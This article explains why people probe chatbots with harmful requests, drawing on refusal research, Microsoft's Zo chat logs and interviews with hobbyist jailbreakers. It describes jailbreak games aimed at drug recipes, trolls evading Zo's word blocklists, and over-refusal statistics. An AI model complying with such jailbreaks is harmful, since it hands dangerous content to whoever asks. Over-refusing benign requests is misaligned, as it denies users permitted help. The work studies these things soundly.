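# Why people ask chatbots for harmful or illegal things, and what records of public use show about refusals

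## What boundary testing is and how chatbots refuse

Boundary testing, or probing, means asking a chatbot for something provocative, harmful or illegal to see how it responds. People make such requests for very different reasons, which often can't be determined from the wording. For example, "how do I make a bomb?" could come from a curious child, a novelist writing a scene, a troll who wants a screenshot, a user checking whether the filter works, or someone planning an attack.

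The chatbot receives the same text from all five. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models can rely only on information in the current interaction and rarely know a user's intent. To learn the motive, researchers have to read the messages before and after, read the same person's other conversations, or ask the person.

Strictly speaking, not all five are testing a boundary. The troll and the user checking the filter care about how the chatbot reacts, while the novelist and the attacker want the content and would prefer not to meet a boundary. The child could be doing either. A researcher who has only the typed sentence cannot tell these people apart, so any count of boundary testing based on text alone will probably include some who were not testing anything.

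The requests also vary. A provocative request is for something offensive or embarrassing, such as racist jokes, that gives nobody a new means of doing damage. A harmful request can be legal, such as one for a diet far below safe limits, which would hurt anyone who followed it. An illegal request is for help with a crime, such as fraud. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, similarly distinguishes contentious material, legal acts that do moderate harm to others, and minor crimes that hurt only the person committing them. The categories overlap. Bomb instructions are harmful and usually illegal to act on, and when the troll asks for them, the request is also provocative.

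A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request. If the request was harmless, the reply is an over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal slightly more narrowly, as the denial of a query that sounds harmful but is benign. The standard examples usually sound harmful because of one alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) uses a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty.

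A jailbreak is an attempt to get a chatbot to produce what it would otherwise refuse. Sources define the term differently, which affects how many attempts they count. In discussing security, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses it for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a survey of British adults, use it for any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. They asked people whether they had ever tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused. By that measure, someone who simply asks again after a refusal has attempted a jailbreak.

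### How a refusal comes about

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns statistical patterns from a huge quantity of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good replies, including refusals, and on preferences. In this second method, people or another model compare or score candidate replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Constitutional AI, a variant from Anthropic, a model does much of the judging, using a list of written principles.

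The scoring can push towards answering as well as towards refusing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses two scoring models. One rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts, the other checks whether the reply is a refusal, and the reward is the average of the two scores. The paper also has a five-step scale of severity: a direct answer, a hedged or partial reply, a plain refusal, a refusal that cites policy, and a response that blocks even safe related questions, scolds the user or ends the conversation.

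Developers need the counter-pressure because training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse some harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. Harmful training examples contain ordinary wording as well as openly harmful words, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. To take an invented example, if enough harmful examples begin with "give me step-by-step instructions", the model may become more likely to refuse a baking request that uses the phrase. In the model's internal representation, the harmless questions it rejected were closer to these ordinary cues than the harmless questions it accepted.

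How severe the spillover is depends heavily on who trained the model. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 openly downloadable models on four sets of prompts, measuring how often each model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Across the models, the two failure rates were almost unrelated (correlation −0.032), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. Airavata, an Indian model, had the highest over-refusal rate but still complied with 11.70% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%.

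Many of these models are small and all are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use now. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

Companies also have to decide which requests their chatbots should refuse, and the large ones now publish much of what they decided. OpenAI separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can. The hard rules prohibit help with making a bomb. Abuse is prohibited only by default, so a user who asks for a "roast", meaning insults for fun, should generally get one. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that its models should never give detailed bomb-building instructions but encouraged thoughtful answers on difficult subjects. That seems to allow a chatbot to help the novelist write the scene without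 explaining how to build the device.

These documents also shape training. Anthropic uses its constitution to train later versions of Claude. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a recent model, the company's reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply and learn to apply its policies during that step. But the policies describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that training can lag behind the written rules and even teach behaviour that conflicts with them.

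Anthropic's answer to the problem of the five askers is to have Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the reply that works best across all of them, instead of guessing about the individual. This makes Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic gives the example of a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who send it are probably curious or worried about safety, and the facts are easy to find, so Claude can say which chemicals to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant if a user demands detailed step-by-step instructions.

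This reasoning depends on a base rate, which is how common something is in a whole group before any individual case is examined. Here it is the share of askers who intend harm, and it has to be considered together with the damage they could do and the benefit of the answer to everyone else. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use the result to hurt others. It would allow other tasks even if most of the people asking meant harm, because they could do so little with the answer. The reasoning is only as reliable as the guess about who is asking, which is a practical reason to find out who actually does.

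Sometimes the wording of a request does reveal the user's motive, or appears to. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to a user who says they want the knife to kill their sister, and it may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user then claims to be joking. People who write such things only to get a reaction therefore receive the same response as people who are serious.

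Alongside the main model, companies run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. Developers can train a classifier on labelled samples or have a model reason directly from a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a tool of the second kind and acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good samples can still perform better.

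Classifiers miss some harmful requests, so Anthropic sets its own to trigger on some likely benign ones too, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5, whose underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, than for any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, but also describes the filters as quite sensitive.

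A company can move this line at any time. In August 2026 Anthropic redefined which biology content to block and retrained the classifier on new data (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that biology blocks fell by about 85%, while virology and toxicology with possible dangerous uses remained blocked. A student blocked in July might have got an answer to the same question a month later. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless uses out of caution.

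The five askers could also get different replies to the same sentence because of the product they use or the account they hold. Anthropic found that its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than directly through the programming interface, because the website adds a system prompt that includes safety guidance. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

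Chatbots respond to harmful requests in several ways. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. In 77% of cases the model refused, meaning that it replied without providing what the prompt asked for. It complied fully in 17% and partly in 4%, and in the remaining 2% a safety filter blocked the request and the model returned no message. Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and readers had to infer the rest. Seventy per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, which puts the fault in the request, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the system's own rules. In 39% the model also supplied something safer. This resembles what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which answers the harmless part of a request and leaves out the dangerous part.

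Li and colleagues chose their prompts to cover 14 kinds of harm, so the 77% refusal rate does not measure how often chatbots refuse ordinary users. The differences between topics are probably more informative. Models refused 95% of the prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those seeking specialised advice.

### Why the same prompt can get two different replies

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it draws each token at random from a set of weighted possibilities. *Please refuse to answer me!* gives the standard formula, which in simplified form is

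yₙ ~ P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₙ is the nth token of the reply. Each draw affects the weights for the next, so two runs that part ways early can end as a refusal and an answer. A setting called temperature controls how much the less likely tokens get a chance. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest one.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how this affects refusals by giving 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of draws). Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5–12% did, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic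 and to inconsistent labelling. Not every change is large, since a shift from refusal to a heavily hedged partial answer counts.

The bomb question is probably one of the steadier prompts, since prompts with blunt words such as "bomb" or "kill" varied less, although the correlation was weak (0.18). Requests for copyrighted text varied far more than any other kind. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the much larger models behind popular chatbots may behave differently.

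A refusal in a conversation record is only one of the replies the model might have given to the same prompt. For one of the four models, a single reply agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time, which is good but leaves many exceptions in a large collection. When a user sends the same words again and gets an answer, the model may have answered by chance, not because the user outwitted it.

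### What people say, what logs record, what tests find

Researchers can ask people why they make these requests, but people can report only what they noticed, remember and are willing to admit. Someone planning an attack, for example, is unlikely to disclose it. When Grosse and Ebert tried out their questionnaire, it listed two motives for jailbreaking, and volunteers suggested a third, testing boundaries. The volunteers also found the jailbreak questions unclear, and Grosse and Ebert acknowledge that people may do what researchers call jailbreaking without realizing it.

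Conversation logs record what real users typed and what the chatbot answered, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Two large research collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, hold conversations from people who received free access to chatbots. Researchers often sort such collections with a moderation classifier, a program that scores text for categories such as violence or sexual content. Logs do not record motive, so the five bomb questions would appear as five identical lines. The rest of a conversation can help reveal the motive, though many users may send only one message. OpenAI notes that in its tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the intent can become clear in context.

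In a controlled test the researchers choose the prompts themselves, so they know exactly what the chatbot was asked and can repeat the test. Red-teaming, a related method, is organised testing in which people act as adversaries and report what they find. The weakness of chosen prompts is that they are unlike ordinary traffic. OpenAI built its safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A test of the bomb question could show how often a chatbot answers it, but not how many children, novelists and trolls send it.

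## Microsoft's Zo: motives read from 2,000 users' chat histories

Microsoft held the chat histories of more than a million people who talked to Zo, a chatbot it ran from late 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), Brinkman and Grudin studied the complete histories of 2,000 of these users to work out what each person wanted.

Microsoft had reason to care about its users' motives. In March 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept conversations going by repeating and elaborating on what people wrote. A coordinated group of trolls exploited weaknesses in its defences to make it produce racist and sexually explicit posts. These included Holocaust denial and calls for lynching, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Microsoft took Tay down after sixteen hours. Later that year it launched Zo, with stronger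 defences and a team that monitored conversations almost as they happened.

Microsoft presented Zo as a quirky 21-year-old woman, and people chatted with it on the messaging apps Facebook Messenger, Kik and GroupMe. Zo chose its replies from an index instead of generating them with a large language model. The index held more than 80 million pairs of statements and replies that its engineers had collected from public discussion forums. When a user typed something, the software searched the index for similar statements, ranked the matches and returned the reply paired with one of them. It kept almost nothing from earlier in the conversation, so it could praise a singer and later condemn the same singer.

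Zo's software sorted each message before answering. Ordinary talk went to the index, common questions such as "how old are you?" got a prewritten answer, and certain phrases started a game or another "skill". If a message looked problematic, the software blocked it and replied with a prewritten line meant to change the subject. Users who repeatedly triggered the block got a timeout, during which Zo did not respond. Blocks and timeouts were the closest Zo came to refusing, though they depended largely on lists of words and phrases that staff maintained.

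### How the judges assigned a motive

Brinkman and Grudin's team drew the 2,000 users from about a million people who had chatted with Zo one-to-one in its first year. They took 500 from each of four platforms, counting GroupMe's direct messages separately from GroupMe itself. They then resampled until they also had similar numbers of users from each period of the year and each pattern of use.

To build the categories, seven data analysts and two programme managers read 100 logs and wrote a card about each user. They sorted the cards into clusters and wrote a fictional profile for each main type, with a background and typical phrases, to help the judges picture such a person. They settled on seven motives, divided into 18 narrower ones. A separate label, "Uninterested", covered the 26% of users who tried Zo very briefly and left.

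Three randomly chosen judges then read each user's full log, and each picked one main motive. If they disagreed, the team added judges one at a time, up to seven in total, until three had chosen the same motive. For 133 users (6.6%), no three judges agreed.

The other 93.4%, which Brinkman and Grudin take as support for their categories, is weaker support than it sounds, because many of the individual labels must have been close calls. The first three judges agreed on only 20% of users, and 30% of users needed six or seven judges. As Brinkman and Grudin describe the rule, three matching votes were enough even among seven judges, and seven people choosing labels at random would produce three matching votes about 40% of the time. The judges still did much better than chance, since three random choices would all match only about 2% of the time.

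The team also never asked the users what they wanted. The analysts who devised the categories had spent months reading logs for signs of trouble, which may have made them quick to suspect bad intentions. When the judges disagreed, those in the minority often thought the user was a troll.

### The seven motives and their shares

Brinkman and Grudin excluded the uninterested users when calculating the shares. An exchange is one message from the user and Zo's reply. The last two columns are averages per user.

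| Motive | What the user seemed to want | Share of interested users | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Talk for its own sake | 31.2% | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Testing | To find out what Zo could do | 16.7% | 21.1 | 60.2 |
| Trolling | To get an offensive reply out of Zo | 16.1% | 18.9 | 72.2 |
| Skills | Games and other set activities | 11.9% | 7.5 | 40.0 |
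| Adult | Sexual or romantic role-play | 10.1% | 24.1 | 90.2 |
| Companionship | A non-sexual relationship | 9.2% | 18.5 | 127.0 |
| Abuse | To insult or dominate Zo | 10.1% in their table, 4% in their text | 12.3 | 46.0 |

The 10.1% figure for abuse looks like a copying error. It is identical to the adult figure and brings the column's total to 105.3%. The other six motives total 95.2%, which leaves 4.8% for abuse, closer to the 4% given in the text.

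None of these shares describes Zo's users as a whole, because the team took 500 people from each platform regardless of its size. As an invented example, if 90% of users were on a platform where 10% were trolls, and the rest were on a platform where 30% were, trolls would make up 12% of all users (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%) but 20% of a sample with equal numbers from each platform. Correcting for this would require weighting each platform's rate by its real share of users, and doing the same for the other characteristics that the team balanced. A balanced sample is still a sensible choice for the study's aim of finding out what kinds of users exist and how they differ.

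Leaving out the uninterested users also raises the other groups' shares. With the uninterested included, testers and trolls each fall to roughly 11 or 12% of the sample.

### Testers and people who liked to argue

According to Brinkman and Grudin, almost everyone began by asking Zo a few questions to test how good it was, then either found something they enjoyed or stopped. The 16.7% includes only people who kept testing and never developed another main interest, so it greatly understates how common testing was. Testing is also one of the less reliable labels, because judges disagreed about it more than about any other motive. A user who is still testing a chatbot's conversation can look much like one who simply enjoys it.

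Most of this testing was innocent. General testers asked things like "What is 1+1?", jumped from topic to topic and perhaps showed Zo to their friends. Technical testers knew something about how chatbots work and asked harder questions. They seemed to feel they had won when they "defeated" Zo, and enthusiasts who break newer chatbots describe a similar pleasure. Some technical testers tried to teach Zo basic concepts or typed in made-up command languages, which Brinkman and Grudin compare to the prompt engineering people later used on ChatGPT.

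However, defeating a chatbot with a calculus question is not boundary testing. Brinkman and Grudin have no category for curious users who ask for something forbidden just to see what happens. The judges could have called such a user a tester or a troll, depending on the rest of the log, so neither 16.7% nor 16.1% measures the share of boundary testers.

Adversarial users also challenged Zo, but Brinkman and Grudin count them under conversation because they came to argue. They brought up controversial subjects and kept prodding until Zo took a position they disagreed with, then tried to change that position, usually without much anger. Zo's position often changed because it had so little memory. The users believed they had persuaded it and were pleased.

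### Trolls

The typical troll wanted to embarrass Microsoft by posting an offensive reply from Zo on social media. Trolls usually started by trying a range of subjects, such as politics, drugs and race. When Zo engaged with one, they tried variations on it to get the worst reply they could. Those in organised groups reported back so that others could join in. The monitoring team could see this happen when a problematic term suddenly became common, then declined once staff had blocked it.

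Brinkman and Grudin put alt-right trolls in a separate category. These users concentrated on race and identity politics, were disgusted when Zo seemed liberal and excited when it seemed racist, and threatened to publish Microsoft employees' personal details. They may have found a racist reply satisfying in itself as well as useful for embarrassing the company.

The largest attack lasted six days. More than 900 people, organised through the message boards 4chan and 8chan, sent Zo almost 200,000 messages. That is over 200 each, while the trolls in the sample averaged 72 exchanges over all their sessions. Monitors noticed the attack when "Tay" suddenly grew in a word cloud showing the words users typed most often. They used later word clouds to find the offensive terms the attackers were sharing, blocked those terms as they appeared, and eventually fought off the attack. The attackers were less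 than 0.1% of Zo's users, so a chatbot can face a serious campaign even if trolls are rare among its users.

Some trolling hurt people outside Microsoft. Zo offered a helpline link to users who expressed suicidal intentions. When trolls discovered this, they faked distress to send emergency services to false alarms, and Microsoft had to withdraw the feature for everyone, including people in real distress.

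### Abusers

Abusers attacked the chatbot itself, in non-sexual ways, and seemed to want emotional release or a feeling of superiority. Unlike trolls, they did not need an audience. The users Brinkman and Grudin call venting abusers often began with ordinary conversation, took offence at a reply, ignored Zo's apologies and ended up insulting it. Raging abusers often cursed without any real conversation, frequently in capital letters.

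Manipulators were more patient. They might start as testers or ordinary conversationalists, then demand that Zo call them "master" or try to wear it down in a way that resembled brainwashing. A few chatted almost daily, built elaborate stories and noticed small changes after engineering updates. They were among the most engaged users in the study. Manipulators kept up the role-play whatever Zo replied.

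### What blocking did

A timeout usually made raging users angrier, and they went on cursing whether or not Zo replied. Users with an adult motive triggered more blocks than any other group, and many of them wrote the block into the role-play. They treated Zo as a *tsundere*, a type of character who is cold or hostile at first and gradually warms to the other person, so a polite deflection gave them a reason to continue.

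Trolls worked at avoiding blocks, so they were not the leading source of them. This makes blocked messages an unreliable measure of deliberate boundary testing. A count of Zo's blocks would have over-represented angry and amorous users and missed many of the people trying hardest to get past its defences.

As Microsoft tried to keep up with these users, its list of trigger words and phrases soon passed 100,000 entries in more than a dozen categories. Words such as "shoot" and "weed" also have innocent uses, so the engineers had to build tools that took more account of context. Brinkman and Grudin write that maintaining the safeguards was extremely costly and affected the mental health of employees who worked on them.

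The list still led to mistakes in both directions. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes telling Zo "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" and getting replies that shut the subject down. Without the words about being Muslim, the same complaint got a sympathetic answer and a question about what had happened, so a single word caused the over-refusal. But a BuzzFeed News reporter got Zo to call the Quran "very violent", although Microsoft had programmed it to avoid religion.

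Some of the anger carries over to chatbots built on language models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for hostile wording, counting insults, threats, aggressive demands and jailbreak phrases. The odds that a user's next message contained such wording were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies (an odds ratio of 1.97, adjusted for factors such as reply length). Adjusting for earlier hostility by the user as well lowered the ratio to 1.72. People who make provocative requests are more likely both to meet refusals and to be rude, so the refusals may not have caused all the difference. The search flagged only about 2% of user messages overall, which implies that most refusals drew no hostile reply.

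Zo's designers made it go silent when users were abusive, but current assistants vary in how they respond. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants scripted conversations in which a user with a harmless task becomes steadily more insulting. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in 24 of 48 cases, with no offer to resume. Claude Fable 5 never did this. It stepped back in 42 cases but always made clear that help was still available. GPT-5.5 carried on with substantive work in 38. Because the insults were scripted, the comparison does not show which responses would calm a real person and which would provoke one, as Zo's timeouts did.

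### Do people lose their inhibitions with machines?

A common explanation for behaviour like this is the online disinhibition effect, the tendency of some people to disclose or act out more online than they would in person. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, Suler (2004) distinguishes a benign form, in which people share secrets or are unusually kind, from a toxic form, in which they insult or threaten others or visit places they would never go offline. Zo's users showed both forms. Some confided in it about depression or bullying, and others cursed at it.

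Suler attributes the effect to six factors that reinforce one another. People online can hide who they are, nobody sees them, and they do not have to deal with an immediate reaction. They may experience the other person as a voice in their own head, treat the exchange as a make-believe world with its own rules, and feel less constrained by authority. Most of these factors fit Zo, and make-believe fits the adult and manipulative users especially well. The lack of an immediate reaction does not fit, because Zo replied straight away. Suler was writing about people who talk to other people, and his account is a theory drawn from clinical psychology, not a measurement.

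In *Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (2015), Hill, Ford and Farreras compared people's conversations with Cleverbot, a web chatbot, and their instant messages to other people. Brinkman and Grudin report that profanity appeared in 80% of the Cleverbot exchanges and 15% of those between people. They interpret this as disinhibition and connect it with evidence that chatbots can work well as non-judgmental counsellors.

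The comparison fits Suler's theory poorly, though. Both groups were typing online, where nobody could see them, so being online cannot by itself explain why one swore so much more. If disinhibition is the cause, it must be stronger with a machine, perhaps because there is nobody to offend and nobody whose opinion matters. A more ordinary explanation is that people visited Cleverbot to play with it. It also found its answers by searching what earlier users had typed in similar conversations, so users who swore may well have got swearing back.

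Hewitt and Beaver (2020), in *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents*, object that the Cleverbot comparison took its samples from unrelated settings. They compared customers who contacted the same financial company for the same purposes, using 16,794 conversations with human staff and 27,674 with an automated agent that identified itself as automated. There was very little profanity in the conversations with staff and almost none in those with the automated agent. Customers were curter with the automated agent, however, thanking it about 0.05 times per message, compared with about 0.20 for staff. The two sets of conversations were more than two years apart, so the match is imperfect, but the result makes it hard to believe that talking to a machine is enough to make people abusive.

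People's reasons for using a chatbot seem to matter more. A bank customer who wants a fee waived has no reason to swear at the software, but a Cleverbot visitor may have wanted to see how it would respond to swearing. Hewitt and Beaver suspect that the professional setting kept the customers in their study polite. Motive also seems to matter in the Zo logs. People used the same chatbot on the same apps, but those who wanted companionship mostly typed pleasant, everyday words, while those who came to abuse Zo typed many misogynistic and homophobic ones.

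Suler also warns against treating disinhibited behaviour as a person's "true self". Someone who is aggressive online and restrained in person has both tendencies, and neither is more real. By that reasoning, a log full of abuse of Zo is poor evidence that the user would treat people the same way.

### From Zo to present assistants

Zo differed from today's assistants most in what users could get from it. It offered opinions and small talk but had little expertise, and Brinkman and Grudin note that its team never had to contend with weapon creation. The worst thing a troll could extract was an offensive sentence. Someone planning an attack had no reason to consult Zo, and a novelist would have got little help with a scene. Its logs are therefore informative about people who want a reaction but contain almost nothing about people who want the content.

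Zo also attracted different users, who met it on social apps where Microsoft offered it as entertainment. *Why do people use ChatGPT?* surveyed 197 early users and found six main motives: productivity, novelty, creative work, learning, entertainment, and social interaction and support. Novelty and entertainment resemble two of Zo's seven motives, testing and conversation, but productivity has no real counterpart among them. The ChatGPT list also lacks trolling and abuse, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because few people would volunteer either in a survey.

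Audiences vary a great deal even among chatbots built on language models. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models from 2023 on one website and found that users wrote something harassing in 0.54% to 7.21% of conversations, depending on the model. Most of this difference appeared in the first message, before the model had replied. Most likely, some models, especially those with few safeguards, attracted people who arrived with such requests. Since the rate varied thirteenfold on a single website, there is little point in applying Zo's 16% for trolling to a chatbot that people use at work.

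The order of events within a conversation may generalize better than the shares. In the same data, jailbreak phrases and aggressive demands were most common in the first message (1.14%) and half as common in the second. Insults and threats became more common later, rising from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. This resembles the difference between Zo's trolls, who arrived with a plan, and its venting abusers, who became abusive after a reply they disliked.

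Zo's closest successors are probably companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship or romance. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of people's relationships with these chatbots, found that users were usually the first to turn a conversation harmful. The chatbots went along with it in 45–70% of cases and rarely refused or deflected, so people who wanted the kind of role-play that Zo tried to block may now meet less resistance.

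## Interviews with people who break chatbots for fun, and the forums they use

Brinkman and Grudin could only infer from chat logs why some of Zo's users enjoyed "defeating" it. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers began asking people directly why they tried to defeat newer chatbots. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; final version in PLOS ONE, January 2025) describes 28 interviews from December 2022 and January 2023. Most of the interviewees broke chatbots in their own time, and most did it simply for fun.

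### How the interviewers worked

The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included machine learning engineers, a game designer, an artist, employees of Microsoft and Google, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed.

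The video interviews averaged 57 minutes each and produced 1,603 minutes of recordings. The interviewers did not explain the aims of the study until the end. They also asked people to share their screens and demonstrate an attempt while thinking aloud, since people often can't describe from memory how they do something they are good at.

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method for studying subjects too new for anyone to have a good hypothesis to test. Researchers build an explanation from what people say. They start analysing with the first interview and use what they learn to shape later ones. For example, the team made the live demonstrations a priority only after the first interview. Researchers stop interviewing when new conversations add little to their categories, a point known as saturation.

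The researchers analyzed the interview transcripts in three stages. In open coding, they attached short tags to anything of interest, producing 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages. In axial coding, they grouped the tags into 16 categories and worked out how the categories were related, such as which were causes of the activity and which were consequences. In selective coding, they chose one central activity and arranged the other categories around it.

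Interviews are useful for discovering which motives exist, but they are a poor measure of how common those motives are. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers, and instead use "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13 and "some" for 4 to 6. Exact counts would not help much, because 28 prominent enthusiasts do not represent everyone who tests a chatbot's limits.

The results also depend on who coded the interviews. Only one person coded 23 of the 28, whereas at least three judges read each of Zo's logs. One of the coders was also an interviewee, evidently Stray, whom the acknowledgements list among the participants. The two original authors invited him to join them because they valued his knowledge of the social questions involved. An insider may catch jokes and jargon that an outsider would miss, but he may also be inclined to view the community favorably.

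### What the interviewees wanted

Inie and colleagues divide the motives into intrinsic ones, where people enjoy the activity itself, and extrinsic ones, where they do it for some reward. Curiosity was a major intrinsic motive. One interviewee would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, try variations, and spend an hour or two on something he had never planned to do.

People who broke chatbots for fun could enjoy themselves even when an attempt failed, whereas someone who needed the answer would have been annoyed. Participant 13 failed to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a Tolkien character, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. He then asked for a story in which the two discussed their feelings, which he found more entertaining than the fight would have been.

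Many interviewees also worried about what AI companies were releasing. One wanted the public to see how quickly safeguards fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, would assume the company had its models under control. Several doubted that offensive replies, which got most of the press coverage, were the most serious problem. The harms they raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on any software that takes ordinary language as input. Inie and colleagues classify this concern as an intrinsic motivation, which is debatable, because someone who breaks a chatbot to prevent harm does it for the result.

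The extrinsic motives were professional and social. Some interviewees worked on company red teams or did research on language models, and others hoped their hobby would get them hired. Many mentioned credit from other enthusiasts or attention on social media. About 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. The interviewers asked explicitly about outside rewards, which may have prompted some of these answers.

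People often had several of these motives at once. Participant 13 told the Tom Bombadil story, challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers from chatbots, and wanted developers to know about a weakness that made some products unsafe to build. A judge who had to pick one main motive for him, as the judges of Zo's logs did, would have left out the others.

The list of motives is also incomplete. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) discusses people who try to jailbreak social media accounts they suspect are bots. A successful attempt exposes the account as software, which is useful to someone arguing with it about politics. Such a user may have no interest in the limits of chatbots.

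### Why ask for a drug recipe?

Some interviewees described games in which the player tries to get the model to produce something it ought to refuse. The targets included a recipe for methamphetamine, ideas for crimes, ways to evade tax, advice on raising the dead and a plan for turning the world into paper clips. To an outsider, the first three look like requests from someone planning to break the law. But players treated them as the same kind of challenge as the last two, which nobody could have wanted for practical use because they are impossible.

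The possible and impossible targets make equally good goals because a chatbot would normally refuse both. One interviewee defined the activity as getting a model to do something its creators did not want it to do. A cake recipe is useless as a target because the model will simply provide it. A drug recipe gives the player an obstacle, a clear way to tell when they have won, and a result that friends can appreciate without technical knowledge. Whether the recipe would work doesn't matter to the game, so the player has no particular reason to check.

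A ready-made target also saves people from having to think of something to do with a chatbot. Participant 10 said that much of the difficulty in using a language model was finding something worth doing with it, and that he was full of ideas once somebody gave him a goal. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attempt.

*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) presents a game, played on an arcade cabinet, in which people try to jailbreak language models. The researchers supply the targets, so players' requests aren't evidence of what they want.

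When people play these games outside sites built for them, their conversation logs are hard to interpret. A player trying to win may ask for the same drug recipe a dozen times in different ways, and so may someone who intends to make the drug. Persistence is therefore weak evidence of criminal intent. The two probably differ, if at all, in what they do after the chatbot complies. The player has finished, while someone who needs the recipe would probably ask about quantities, equipment or whatever else the answer left out. The interviews suggest this difference but do not test it.

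If a player posts a screenshot to prove a win and the recipe in it happens to be accurate, anyone who sees the screenshot can use the recipe.

### Is it really non-malicious?

Inie and colleagues call the activity "LLM red teaming", using the term more broadly than its usual sense of organised testing with a set goal. They define it by five characteristics: people seek out the limits of a model, work by hand, build on one another's discoveries, accept that they often don't know why something works, and have no malicious intent. The researchers could observe much of the first four in demonstrations and public posts, but they had to rely on the interviewees' own accounts for the fifth.

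The researchers were also unlikely to meet anyone who would contradict that claim. They looked for people who published their results and would agree to a recorded interview, and 26 of the 28 participants agreed to be thanked in the paper by name or pseudonym. A fraudster would have had good reason to drop out at each of these stages. Even these participants cared how they came across. One who had talked about subjugating AI systems asked the researchers, half joking, not to put his name on the remark.

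Inie and colleagues accept that people were unlikely to tell them about illegal activity, but say their subject is the open sharing of jailbreaks. They argue that a person who kept the results secret would fall outside their definition of red-teaming, because red-teaming imitates attacks to reveal weaknesses. They agree that jailbreaking in general can be malicious.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the absence of malice part of the definition of a red teamer. If an interviewee had confessed to fraud, the researchers would have had to classify him as something else, and the definition would not have had to change. The interviews still show that some people ask chatbots for drug recipes and ideas for crimes, sometimes very persistently, and can give a believable account of why they do not want to use the answers. Nobody can tell from 28 interviews what share of all such requests comes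 from people like these.

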